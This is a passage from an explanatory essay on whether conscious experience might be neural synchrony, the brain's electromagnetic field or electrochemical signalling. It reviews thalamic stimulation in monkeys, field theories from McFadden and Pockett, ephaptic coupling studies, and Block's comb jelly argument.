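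The rival theory in the collaboration, global neuronal workspace theory, predicted brief synchrony between the visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The preregistered phase measure didn't support this either, although the measure based on strength did in the electrode data. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 assessment, concludes that the results are more informative about the limits of current measurements than about the theories. Ferrante and colleagues also say that other synchrony theories don't share integrated information theory's prediction about posterior synchrony. Their result therefore counts against one proposed location, frequency and duration, but a theorist could still identify experience with synchrony inside a single area or between areas that nobody compared.

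Recordings from animals can sample V1 more densely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second collaboration will test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

A correlation between synchrony and awareness would be more convincing if restoring the synchrony restored awareness. *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind on two macaques. The researchers kept the monkeys under isoflurane or propofol for at least two hours, then passed current through 16 electrode contacts in the central lateral thalamus, which connects with the frontal and parietal cortex. When the stimulation worked, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached with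 their arms and reacted to a pinch. The effects mostly faded soon after the current stopped.

At sites where stimulation could rouse the monkeys, 50 Hz did so reliably, but 2, 10 and 200 Hz did not. Stimulation worked best near the centre of the central lateral thalamus.

The team also measured coherence, which is how consistently two signals vary together at a given frequency. Anaesthesia increased coherence between the two cortical areas in the delta band and reduced it at all higher frequencies. Effective stimulation partly reversed this, increasing alpha and gamma coherence in particular pathways. So the synchrony that went with wakefulness was not limited to 40 or 50 Hz.

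Redinbaugh and colleagues suggest that 50 Hz stimulation may have woken the monkeys partly by imitating the firing rate of some neurons in the central lateral thalamus, which normally fire about 40 to 50 times per second when monkeys are awake. The stimulation also increased spiking in the deep layers of one of the two cortical areas. A gamma rhythm may therefore not be what woke the monkeys. An experimenter could separate rhythm from rate by delivering 50 pulses per second at irregular intervals. If the monkeys still woke, a regular 50 Hz input would not be necessary, though the cortex might still produce a rhythm of its own.

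Other experiments make 50 Hz look less special. Redinbaugh and colleagues note that earlier studies changed arousal in people, monkeys and rodents with electrical stimulation at 100 to 200 Hz. They think their smaller, more precisely placed electrodes may explain some of the difference. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022) also roused anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating the central thalamus, and the monkeys' arousal switched on and off with the current.

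Stimulation can also reduce consciousness. The review *Thalamus and consciousness* describes an awake primate in which stimulating the central lateral thalamus caused episodes resembling absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding. The effect depended on frequency. In another experiment, high-frequency light stimulation of the same region increased arousal, while low-frequency stimulation made animals stop what they were doing. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* (Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the direction of the effect depends on the target and settings. The timing of neural activity clearly matters for being awake, but a thalamic rhythm, like the receptors that anaesthetics act on, could turn experience on or off without being part of it.

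### Resonance outside the brain

Hunt and Schooler go much further than Crick and Koch. Their general resonance theory starts from panpsychism, the view that all matter has some experience, however slight. They also assume that everything physical oscillates and that nearby things start to oscillate together if they are strongly enough connected. They conjecture that a shared resonance combines many tiny subjects of experience into a larger one. Since all matter already has experience on this theory, resonance is only meant to explain why a brain has a single rich experience while a pile of sand has only the separate, minimal experiences of its particles.

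They calculate the maximum size of a conscious subject as the distance a signal travels in one cycle, which is its speed divided by its frequency. Gamma waves travelling at 10 metres per second at 40 Hz cover 25 centimetres per cycle, which is longer than a human brain. Their figures for beta waves, 0.23 metres per second at 25 Hz, give less than a centimetre.

Hunt and Schooler's examples of resonance include lasers and fireflies that flash in unison. The theory seems to imply that a synchronised swarm has an experience of its own, unless something else rules this out. The distance rule doesn't obviously do so, because light crosses a meadow in far less time than the gap between flashes, although the insects take longer to react. Stephen Grossberg, whose adaptive resonance theory Hunt and Schooler cite, holds that all conscious states are resonant states but that some resonant states are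 not conscious. He would need some further property to distinguish the conscious ones.

Hunt and Schooler give philosophical reasons for panpsychism, but the brain studies don't support it over the view that experience exists only in brains. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, which Hunt co-wrote, adds that resonance is similar but not identical to synchrony, and that electromagnetic fields are the primary seat of consciousness. On this view, the fields have experiences, and shared rhythm unites those experiences.

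### Metronomes and power grids

Metronomes on a board that can roll from side to side gradually start to tick together, and the phase-locking value (PLV) between any two of them is then close to 1. The PLV can be calculated for anything with a phase, and *Advanced heart disease classification based on multi-channel heart sound coupling features* uses it on recordings of heartbeats. If experience were simply synchronised oscillation, the metronomes would have it.

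A theorist could exclude metronomes by requiring a gamma frequency, such as 40 Hz, because metronomes tick far more slowly. That requirement wouldn't exclude a national power grid, whose generators produce voltages that oscillate in step at 50 or 60 Hz across hundreds of kilometres. A theorist who denies that the grid is conscious has to add another requirement, such as a certain medium, place or content.

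| What experience requires | What this newly excludes | What still qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma synchrony | Metronomes | A power grid |
| Gamma synchrony of living neurons | A power grid | A slice of rodent brain that produces gamma rhythms in a dish |
| Gamma synchrony between areas of a living animal's cortex | The slice, and any octopus | Some anaesthetised cats |
| Gamma synchrony of units that represent features of one object | A power grid and, presumably, the slice | Some anaesthetised cats, and perhaps an artificial system |

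Each added requirement makes the property finer-grained. The second row restricts the material in which the rhythm occurs, and the third restricts its location. These restrictions again raise the questions of what counts as a neuron and why an animal without a cortex couldn't feel pain. We can't answer them by appealing to the rhythm, because it would be the same rhythm in another material or another part of the body.

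The fourth row instead restricts what the synchronised activity represents. It is finer than gamma synchrony alone, but neither finer nor coarser than the second row. Living neurons can synchronise without representing anything, and something other than a neuron might represent a feature. The fourth row fits the binding problem best, since Crick and Koch introduced synchrony to explain how the features of an object are grouped. But what a cell represents depends on its connections, as with the cells for horizontal lines. Most of what distinguishes one experience from another would then lie in the network, and the rhythm would only mark which parts of the network are conscious together.

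Even that smaller part may not belong to the rhythm. In Fries's theory, synchrony matters because it lets one group of neurons respond to another. Suppose two areas could exchange the same signals at irregular intervals and the experience stayed the same. The experience would then be what the signals do, and the rhythm would be one way of delivering them.

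## Could experience be the brain's electromagnetic field?

Neurons that fire in step produce a stronger electromagnetic field than neurons that fire at random. If experience is this field, that might explain why synchronous firing accompanies experience. According to *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett separately proposed this explanation in 2002. On this view, neurons matter because they generate the field, and anything else that generated the same field would have the same experience.

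### How small currents make a field

When a synapse excites the top of a pyramidal cell's apical dendrite, positive ions flow into the cell and leave the fluid outside slightly negative. Current then runs down inside the cell and out near the cell body, where the fluid becomes slightly positive. The cell acts as a dipole, with negative and positive poles a short distance apart. Pockett (2012) explains in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* that the dipoles of neighbouring pyramidal cells add together because their apical dendrites all point towards the brain's surface. The stellate cells of the cortex's fourth layer have dendrites that spread in every direction, so their dipoles mostly cancel.

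The resulting voltage changes in the tissue, called local field potentials, come mainly from currents at synapses and only slightly from spikes. Blocking the synapses in Gidon's replay thought experiment would therefore change the field but not the spikes. If a field theory is right, this could change the experience.

Timing matters as much as alignment. Suppose 10,000 aligned cells each contribute a small voltage that oscillates at the same frequency. If they are in phase, the total is 10,000 times one cell's voltage. If their phases are random, most of the voltages cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000, or 100, times one cell's, which is as much as 100 synchronised cells would produce.

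At distances much larger than the dipole itself, the voltage it produces in uniform tissue is

V = I d cos θ / (4πσr²)

Here I is the current, d the distance between the poles, σ the tissue's conductivity, r the distance from the dipole and θ the angle from its axis. The electric field is how steeply the voltage changes across space, so it weakens with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the voltage to a quarter and the field to an eighth. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, estimates that one firing neuron disturbs the field over only about 80 micrometres, a region containing at most about 200 neurons. The field of a wide sheet of aligned cells reaches further, which is why EEG electrodes can detect cortical activity through the skull.

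Researchers measure electric fields in volts per metre (V/m), and 1 V/m equals 1 millivolt per millimetre. The first three figures in the table come from *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* and *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026). Hunt and MacIver favour field theories. The last two figures are standard estimates.

| Electric field | Approximate strength (V/m) |
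|---|---|
| Weakest field that affects neural circuits | 0.1 |
| Weak current applied through the scalp | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| The brain's own field | Up to about 6 |
| Magnetic pulse used to stimulate the brain | 100 |
| Field inside a resting neuron's membrane | 10,000,000 |

### Which feature of the field?

McFadden starts from the binding problem. A logic gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 combines two pieces of information, but the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears, and a single digit can't record both. He thinks neurons also combine information only over time, whereas a field combines contributions from many sources at once. He identifies experience with information that the brain's field integrates in this way and that also influences neurons. On his theory, experience is unified because a brain has only one field. He adds that people can't read and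 hold a conversation at the same time because two conscious thoughts would interfere in that one field, like ripples from two stones in a pond.

However, adding contributions together also loses information. At one point and one moment, an electric field has only a strength and a direction, and countless arrangements of charges would produce the same strength and direction. McFadden compares the brain's field to a television signal that phones can pick up anywhere. But a phone recovers the programme by following the signal over time, and that is how McFadden says neurons combine information. The details of a visual scene could instead be in the pattern of the field across the brain, but they would then be spread over many places, as they are among neurons.

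After surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, patients sometimes behave as if they had two separate streams of consciousness. Yet their brains presumably still have one electromagnetic field. McFadden replies that fields weaken too quickly to unite the hemispheres unless synchronised neurons relay the pattern across, and that the surgery cuts this relay. His reply fits the patients' behaviour, but it means that nerve fibres help to unify experience, which the theory was supposed to explain by the field.

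Pockett identifies experiences with spatial patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. In her 2012 paper she proposes that every conscious pattern has a negative layer near the surface of the cortex and two positive layers below it, with a neutral layer between the positive ones. The neutral layer corresponds to the stellate cells of layer 4. The areas of cortex that start movements lack layer 4, so by her proposal they shouldn't produce experiences.

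Pockett supports this with a 2009 study of awake patients undergoing brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made them want to move, and stronger stimulation made them believe they had moved when they hadn't. Stimulating the premotor cortex made them move, but they firmly denied moving. This fits her hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because she arrived at the neutral layer by asking how areas that start movements without awareness differ anatomically. She also proposes recording at several depths in an animal's cortex to see whether the pattern disappears under anaesthesia, which would be a better test.

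Pockett's patterns exist only within a few millimetres of the cells that produce them. She uses this to explain why experiences are private, since one person's patterns don't reach another person's brain. But this short range makes it harder to explain how sights and sounds form a single experience. When someone sees a violinist and hears the music, the patterns in visual and auditory cortex are centimetres apart, so the field alone doesn't join the sight to the sound.

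McFadden's theory has the opposite problem. He points out that the universe has a single electromagnetic field, so if belonging to one field were enough to unify experiences, everyone's experiences would be unified. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue that any theory that explains how experiences combine must also explain where the combining stops. They ask why experience has a definite boundary, why it belongs to people rather than to cells or groups of people, why it is private and how it seems to continue over time.

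Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer with topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a loop is closed. Field lines can form closed structures, and they suggest that some of these enclose a pocket that briefly exchanges no information with its surroundings at the same wavelengths. In their proposal, each pocket has its own experience, which includes everything inside the pocket. A brain might contain billions of pockets, most with only rudimentary experiences. Our experiences would belong to the pockets that enclose activity from the brain's short-term memory. Each would last perhaps a few milliseconds, and memory would make the sequence feel continuous.

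This would give experience a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. But magnetic field lines almost always form closed loops, so closed loops alone don't isolate a region. Some of Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's main examples of stronger closure are knotted beams of light, with wavelengths under a thousandth of a millimetre. The brain's rhythms correspond to electromagnetic waves far longer than a head, so these examples don't show that the brain's field could form such knots. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose mapping the field to look for pockets and then disrupting them with electromagnetic pulses. They predict that disrupting the right pocket would briefly stop experience altogether, while other disruptions would only change its contents.

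### Metal and mica in the visual cortex

Field theories are older than these proposals. From 1920 onwards, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler argued that seeing a figure depends on a pattern of electric current spreading through the cortex. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this by placing gold pins and strips of gold foil in monkeys' visual cortex. Gold conducts much better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents. Hunt and MacIver report that the team found no disruption of the monkeys' vision and concluded that such currents are "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

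According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley thought that learning depended on the total mass of brain tissue, so he was not defending the rival view that everything depends on specific nerve connections. He even speculated that cutting off the cortex, rotating it by 180 degrees and letting the fibres reconnect at random would not have much effect on behaviour.

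Roger Sperry did think specific connections mattered. In 1955 he and his colleagues made cuts in the visual cortex of cats and inserted tantalum wires, which conduct electricity. In other cats they inserted plates of mica, an insulator, which would force any current to flow around them. The cats could still tell similar shapes apart. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that animals can recognise shapes without the undisturbed currents across the visual cortex that Köhler's theory seems to require.

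These experiments are weaker evidence against current theories. MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that researchers misinterpreted the early results. In their later review, Hunt and MacIver explain that the brain's fields run all through the tissue, while Lashley's team disturbed them only at the surface. This objection applies better to the foil than to the pins, which went into the tissue. However, a pin distorts a field mainly nearby, so patterns a few millimetres across could have survived between the pins. The monkeys might then have had small gaps in their vision, which people with minor damage to the visual system often fail to notice.

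McFadden could also say that the animals didn't need the field to recognise shapes they had practised on. He holds that the field helps people learn a skill by making neurons more or less likely to fire, and that as the synapses change, the skill comes to depend on the wiring alone. If so, the metal and mica should have interfered more with learning a new discrimination than with repeating an old one.

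Pockett doesn't think conscious fields directly cause behaviour, so normal behaviour isn't evidence that the animals' experience was normal. But this makes her theory harder to test, because experimenters learn about an animal's experience only from its behaviour.

### Can weak fields affect neurons?

Neuroscientists call the effect of electric fields on nearby neurons ephaptic coupling, and many have assumed it is negligible. *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics* (Shifman and Lewis, 2018) explains that the fluid between cells conducts well, so the fields that neurons produce there are generally thought too weak to influence them.

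Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick tested the effect in 2010 by applying weak fields to slices of cortex kept alive in a dish. According to *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, both steady and slowly alternating fields changed the slices' activity once they reached 0.5 V/m. Fields imitating those the slices had produced also had an effect.

In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and his colleagues recorded from up to 12 layer 5 pyramidal neurons at once. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* reports that fields changed the voltage across the membranes by less than 0.5 millivolts. A resting neuron typically needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire, so a change this small matters mainly to neurons already close to firing. It still influenced when the recorded neurons fired, particularly if the field fluctuated fewer than 8 times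 a second.

Hunt and MacIver describe an even clearer case from 2019, in which slow waves of activity crossed a cut up to 400 micrometres wide in brain tissue. No synapse could carry a signal across the gap, so the researchers attributed the transmission to the field.

These experiments are strong evidence that fields can affect neurons, but they don't show how much the effect matters in an intact brain. A neuron receives input from thousands of synapses, which could outweigh a half-millivolt change caused by a field. McFadden replies that a single ion channel can be enough to fire a neuron that is already close to firing. A field can also shift the voltage of many neurons in the same direction at once. This could change when a whole population fires, but it isn't evidence that the field carries information as detailed as a face.

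In 2023, Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller looked for the effect in recordings from living animals doing a task that required them to remember a location. Using a model, they found that the field appeared to guide the activity of neurons that held the memory. Hunt and MacIver take this as evidence that fields help form memory networks. But the study didn't manipulate the field. The same neural activity both produces the field and influences later activity, so the field could predict what the neurons did next without causing it.

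Ephaptic effects also seem to be strongest at the wrong frequencies for a theory of consciousness. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* found feedback from fields during slow oscillations, a rhythm of 1 Hz or less that dominates deep sleep. McFadden holds that the strongest field disturbances that can influence firing dominate consciousness, which suggests that people should be vividly conscious in deep sleep. He discusses a similar problem with epileptic seizures, in which neurons synchronise strongly while the person loses consciousness, and answers that such a field contains no information about the outside world. The same answer might work for deep sleep, but then, contrary to what he says, the strength of the field doesn't separate conscious from unconscious activity.

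### Scanners and magnetic pulses

A hospital MRI scanner can surround the head with a magnetic field of 3 tesla, more than a trillion times as strong as the brain's own magnetic field measured outside the head. If experience is an electromagnetic field, one might expect the scanner to change it drastically, but people in scanners still see and think normally.

*Theoretical Models of Consciousness* mentions one reply, that the conductive fluid around the brain blocks outside fields. Such a fluid can block a steady electric field, but a scanner's magnetic field passes through the head. Pockett's better reply is that if experience is a spatial pattern, adding the same amount to the field everywhere leaves the pattern unchanged.

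A scanner's magnetic field isn't completely uniform, though. To form an image, the scanner varies the field across the head, and the variation over one millimetre is millions of times larger than the brain's magnetic field. Pockett's reply therefore works only if experience is a pattern in the electric field, which is how she describes it. Switching the magnetic field on and off also induces electric fields in the head that can be about as strong as the brain's own. These alternate about a thousand times a second, so a defender has to add that only slower patterns count.

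In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that induces an electric field in the brain. A pulse to V1 at the right moment can stop someone from consciously seeing a picture. The induced field typically reaches about 100 V/m, far more than the brain produces, though *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* relays McFadden's argument that the two are about equally strong. The pulses also make neurons fire, as McFadden says, so the change in experience could be due to the firing.

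Pockett proposes a more direct test, which is to cancel a conscious field pattern by applying its exact opposite. If she is right, the experience will disappear. But if the neurons kept firing as before, the person would still describe the experience, because speech depends on neurons, and nobody could tell that it had gone. If the cancelling field changed the firing, the person might report a change, but a neuron theorist could attribute that change to the firing.

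### Is the field only a by-product?

Brain activity might produce the field without being affected by it, just as a locomotive's engine is unaffected by its steam whistle, Thomas Huxley's comparison for consciousness. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think this would make it an extraordinary coincidence that evolution gave all of us experience. They and McFadden can avoid the coincidence by citing evidence that the field influences neurons (ephaptic coupling), provided that the effects are large enough to matter.

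Pockett accepts that consciousness doesn't directly cause voluntary actions. She cites Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before people reported deciding to make a spontaneous movement. When she and Suzanne Purdy had people move because of a specific decision, the activity began at about the time of the reported decision. But in other experiments, people given misleading feedback about when they had moved also changed their estimate of when they had decided to move. Pockett concludes that people infer afterwards that they caused an action, rather than experiencing its start.

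This evidence is about the start of movements and doesn't extend easily to pain. When someone with a stubbed toe says it hurts, we assume the pain is part of the reason. If pain is a field with no effect on neurons, the person would say the same thing without it. Scientists then couldn't use what people say about their experiences to find out which fields are conscious. Pockett can avoid this consequence because she denies only that conscious fields directly drive the neurons that control muscles. A field could influence neighbouring neurons whose signals reach the muscles later, but her theory would then depend on ephaptic coupling as much as McFadden's does.

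### Toasters and divided computers

A toaster also generates an electromagnetic field. McFadden says that a conscious field must be complex enough to encode complex computations and able to communicate its thoughts to another conscious being. These conditions exclude the toaster, but they concern what the field represents and does, so the candidate property is now a field that fills a certain role. McFadden needs his argument about integration to explain why only a field could fill it. He concludes that ordinary computers can't be conscious, though a computer that used fields might be.

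Pockett's condition for conscious experience is that the electromagnetic field has a particular shape, so a device that reproduced that shape would have the experience even if it computed nothing. An octopus has no six-layered cortex, so it could meet the condition only if some other tissue produced the same shape.

A thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2006 seems to favour fields over computation. In it, a computer runs a program that supposedly produces one pain. Every wire and component is thick enough that half of it would do the same job. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through the whole machine, dividing each part in two. There are now two computers, each running the program. Yet no current has changed, because the two halves of each wire were always at the same voltage and nothing was flowing between them.

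If there are now two pains, the sheet has created one without altering any of the machine's activity. Like the idle device in Gidon's network, the sheet would act only if the halves differed, by blocking the currents that would otherwise flow between them. The sheet could also be slightly leaky, and it isn't clear how well it would have to insulate before the second pain began. If there is still only one pain because both halves run the same program, two such computers on different continents would also share a single pain. Bostrom allowed that there could be a fractional amount of experience in between. Campero and colleagues list "slicing problems" among the objections to the view that consciousness depends only on computation.

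A field theorist can say that inserting the sheet doesn't change the experience, because a thin insulator stops current but not a field, and the field here stays almost exactly as it was. But the theorist still has to say how many experiences the field contains. If someone slowly moves the two halves apart, their fields overlap less and less but never separate completely, so the number of experiences is as unclear as it was with the leaky sheet. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's pockets would settle the number, since a closed structure either divides or doesn't, but nobody has yet found such a pocket in a computer or a brain.

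## Could experience be a more abstract electrochemical pattern?

Someone who thinks that neurons' signalling matters, but that the particular molecules don't, can identify experience with a more abstract pattern of electrical and chemical signalling. An octopus could then have experiences even if its receptors were unlike ours. An ordinary computer chip still couldn't, because its parts exchange electrical signals but no chemical ones.

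### Mechanisms below the computation

Block explores this possibility in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), where he argues against computational functionalism, the view that performing certain computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On that view, the computation is the role that matters, and anything that performs it can be the realizer. Block suggests that consciousness may depend on "subcomputational" mechanisms, which are processes in the realizer that a description of the computation leaves out.

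An abacus and an electronic calculator add numbers by different mechanisms, but an abacus works the same way whether it is wooden or iron. Carroll put this example to Block, who agreed that the mechanism might matter and that the material wouldn't. Block therefore doesn't insist on calcium, potassium or chloride ions. He said that neurons built from another material might use other ions, and that the mechanism might even be possible in silicon.

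A computer can carry out the computations that describe freezing without turning any liquid into a solid. Reasoning seems different, because a machine that carries out the computations involved in it is arguably reasoning. Block thinks nobody knows which of these consciousness resembles, and he gives computational and subcomputational properties a 50 per cent chance each of being what matters. The answer affects which other systems are good candidates for consciousness. A sophisticated AI system looks like a better candidate than an insect if we extrapolate from human computation, but a worse one if we extrapolate from human electrochemistry. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) objects that ants' brains also perform elaborate computations, so a functionalist needn't rank insects low.

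Block's main candidate for a subcomputational mechanism is electrochemical signalling, in which electrical signals become chemical ones at a synapse and then electrical ones again in the next cell. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* quotes a 2022 comment in which Block observed that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly in this way, and that it would be foolish to suppose this unimportant. In the 2026 paper, Block also mentions changes in the mix of ions between neurons, again without requiring any particular ion.

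Block anticipates the objection that the mechanism underneath one computation may perform a smaller computation. He replies that some lower level must not be computational, unless the physical world consists of information. This shows that there is a subcomputational level, but not that electrochemical signalling belongs to it. For example, a synapse that changes its strength according to when two neurons fire looks like a small computer.

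### Do comb jellies have an electrical nervous system?

Block supports the electrochemical hypothesis with an argument from evolution. Insects, octopuses, mammals and all other animals that people seriously consider conscious have electrochemical nervous systems. Comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals, seem to be different. According to Block, their nervous system is entirely electrical during at least one stage of life, except where chemical synapses connect it to sense organs and to the parts that move the animal. He told Carroll that comb jellies were an evolutionary "dead end", while the electrochemical line led to much more complex animals.

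His evidence comes from *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023). The team used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a newly hatched comb jelly in three dimensions. The five neurons they traced in the net beneath its skin had fused, and one continuous membrane enclosed them all. Signals could therefore spread through the net without crossing a synapse, and the team found no synapses of any kind between its cells.

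But Burkhardt and colleagues did not find that the net was purely electrical. They didn't record its signals, and they said it was an open question how the net transmits them. Its cells express genes for the ion channels that electrical signalling requires. They also contain packets of neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as chemical signals, and the team suggested that the net might release these along its whole length. Signals travel slowly in comb jellies, which would fit chemical transmission.

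More recent work found chemical synapses well inside the nervous system. Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, reconstructed the gravity-sensing organ of a five-day-old animal of the same species. They traced 1,011 cells, 905 of them inside the organ, and identified 396 chemical synapses. Three large neurons, each formed by fusion and containing two to five nuclei, had synapses onto one another, and the largest also had synapses onto itself. The skin net again had none. Even a very young comb jelly therefore has an electrochemical nervous system with one unusual part, and Block no longer has an example of an animal that manages almost without chemical signalling. It is also unknown how long the fused net lasts. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* points out that the hatchlings in the 2023 study had only a few dozen neurons.

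The comb jellies' place in the animal family tree is also uncertain. Biologists long believed that sponges, which have no neurons, split off first from all other animals. In 2008 Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes across 77 species and found that comb jellies had split off first. According to *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, later studies have switched between the two answers, and the dispute seems no closer to being resolved. In 2023 researchers reported that sponges share certain fused chromosomes with jellyfish, insects and vertebrates but not with comb jellies, which suggests that the fusions happened after comb jellies split off. *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* re-examines the statistics behind that finding. Block acknowledged to Carroll that the question was in flux.

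If comb jellies split off first, their neurons may have evolved separately from ours, and the two designs would be independent. If sponges split off first, comb jellies and humans may have inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the fused net could be a later modification. Either way, we have only one comparison, between groups that differ in many other ways. For instance, comb jellies have no central brain, and many of their neuropeptides occur in no other animals. A commenter on Carroll's site noted that "dead end" is a harsh description of a group that has survived for more than half a billion years, but Block needs only the weaker claim that comb jellies did not give rise to animals with complex behaviour.

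### Learning and inhibition

If animals with more chemical signalling did become more complex, the most likely reason is that chemical synapses are useful. At a typical electrical synapse, current passes directly from one cell to the next, so exciting the first cell tends to excite the second. A chemical synapse can also inhibit the second cell or amplify a weak signal. Past activity can strengthen or weaken these synapses, which is how brains store much of what they learn.

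Block points out that some electrical synapses can also inhibit, so inhibition doesn't require chemistry. Learning is a stronger case for chemistry, since in brains it depends on chemical synapses. But an artificial neural network learns by adjusting numbers that represent the strength of its connections, and it inhibits by making some of them negative. If chemical synapses matter only because they make learning and inhibition possible, a system could have what matters without any chemistry.

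Pelczar contrasts Cao's view that biology matters because of what it enables a brain to do with Block's suggestion that biology contributes something besides its functions. The evolutionary argument fits Cao's view better. Natural selection favours a kind of synapse for its effects, so the spread of chemical synapses is evidence that their effects were useful. We would expect chemical synapses to spread whether experience is the chemical signalling itself or something that the signalling helps a brain to do.

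### Rhythms, life and biological computation

Other biological naturalists propose different properties. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, distinguishes the firing of individual neurons from slower rhythms that can span large parts of the brain, in which charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of many cells. The firing and the rhythms influence each other, but he thinks they are partly distinct.

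Godfrey-Smith is interested in large-scale patterns that many influences can modify at once, and unlike Crick and Koch, he doesn't single out one frequency. He focuses on these patterns because he thinks ordinary experience has a similar form. At any moment it includes a mood, background sounds and the feel of one's body as well as whatever one is attending to. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't favour rhythms in particular, because a computer's state can also reflect many influences at once.

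His other evidence comes from animals. Flies, bees and octopuses have brain rhythms that change with sleep, anaesthesia or attention, much as ours do. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from rhythms in the beta range what a fly was attending to. When they activated a reward circuit to make a less interesting object attractive, both the fly's attention and the rhythm changed. Godfrey-Smith says that changing the rhythm directly would have been more convincing. Researchers have done this in people, using a device on the scalp to make a slow rhythm more synchronised, and the people did better at memory tasks. That is evidence that the rhythms affect how the brain works, though better memory isn't the same as a change in experience. Simple rhythms also occur in jellyfish-like animals, which Godfrey-Smith thinks are probably not conscious. If he is right, rhythm alone isn't enough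 for consciousness.

Godfrey-Smith denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in consciousness. He claims that brains and computers do different things. A computer can model a rhythm by calculating it, but nothing in the machine has to move back and forth at that rhythm. In an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he tied experience more broadly to the activity of living things that use energy to keep themselves going.

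Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that life is central to consciousness. In his account, brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating internal conditions such as heartbeat and blood chemistry. He thinks emotions and other experiences of the body arise from this regulation, which continues down to single cells that constantly rebuild their own parts. Christian de Weerd's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities quotes Seth's view that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Seth allows that life might not have to be carbon-based.

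Being alive is a poor candidate for what an experience is, because a person under deep anaesthesia is alive, and so is someone whose toe has stopped hurting. Seth can reply that he is proposing life as a requirement for consciousness, and that each experience is a particular way in which a living body regulates itself. He would then have to say which kind of regulation a throbbing pain is. De Weerd also notes that many of the properties biological naturalists mention, such as the effects of electric fields on neurons, don't obviously require a system to be alive.

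In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru defend a position they call biological computationalism, which lies between functionalism and biological naturalism. They accept that brains compute but say that brains do so in a special way. Spikes are all-or-nothing events, but they occur within voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously. The brain has no program separate from its tissue, since its activity alters the tissue that carries it out. The need to save energy also shapes how the whole system works.

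These features describe a style of computation, and some are common elsewhere. For example, a thermostat is either on or off, while the temperature of the room varies continuously. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) argues that energy constrains all computing technology and will probably lead engineers to new designs, though not necessarily biological ones.

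Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, rejects the choice between role and realizer. She argues that the two are inseparable in living, conscious beings, so nobody could move the role to another medium. Her main evidence is that processing uses less energy when it exploits the properties of its medium. This is a good reason to expect brains to exploit their chemistry. But efficiency alone doesn't show that the role can't be moved, because a copy that needed a thousand times more power could still perform the same role.

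| Proposal | Physical property | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Signals that alternate between electrical and chemical forms | The ions and, presumably, the transmitters |
| Godfrey-Smith | Large-scale rhythms of charged particles crossing membranes, which affect firing and respond to it | The frequency and the type of brain |
| Seth | Being alive and regulating oneself | Perhaps the whole chemistry, if the system is still alive |
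| Milinkovic and Aru | No single property, but a style of computation bound up with the tissue and its energy supply | Not specified |

### If the ions can vary, why not the whole chemistry?

According to the blog SelfAwarePatterns, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau responded to Block's paper by asking, in effect, "Where's the mechanism?" Block doesn't say how electrochemical signalling would affect experience, and he accepts that finding out would take a breakthrough. The blog's author adds that transmitters seem to affect us by changing which neurons fire next. If an artificial connection changed the firing in the same way, it is unclear what would be missing.

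An identity theorist can reject part of Lau's demand, because if experience is electrochemical signalling, no further mechanism turns the signalling into experience, just as no mechanism turns H2O into water. But we accept that water is H2O because this lets chemists explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Block has no comparable account of why a toothache throbs or why red looks different from green.

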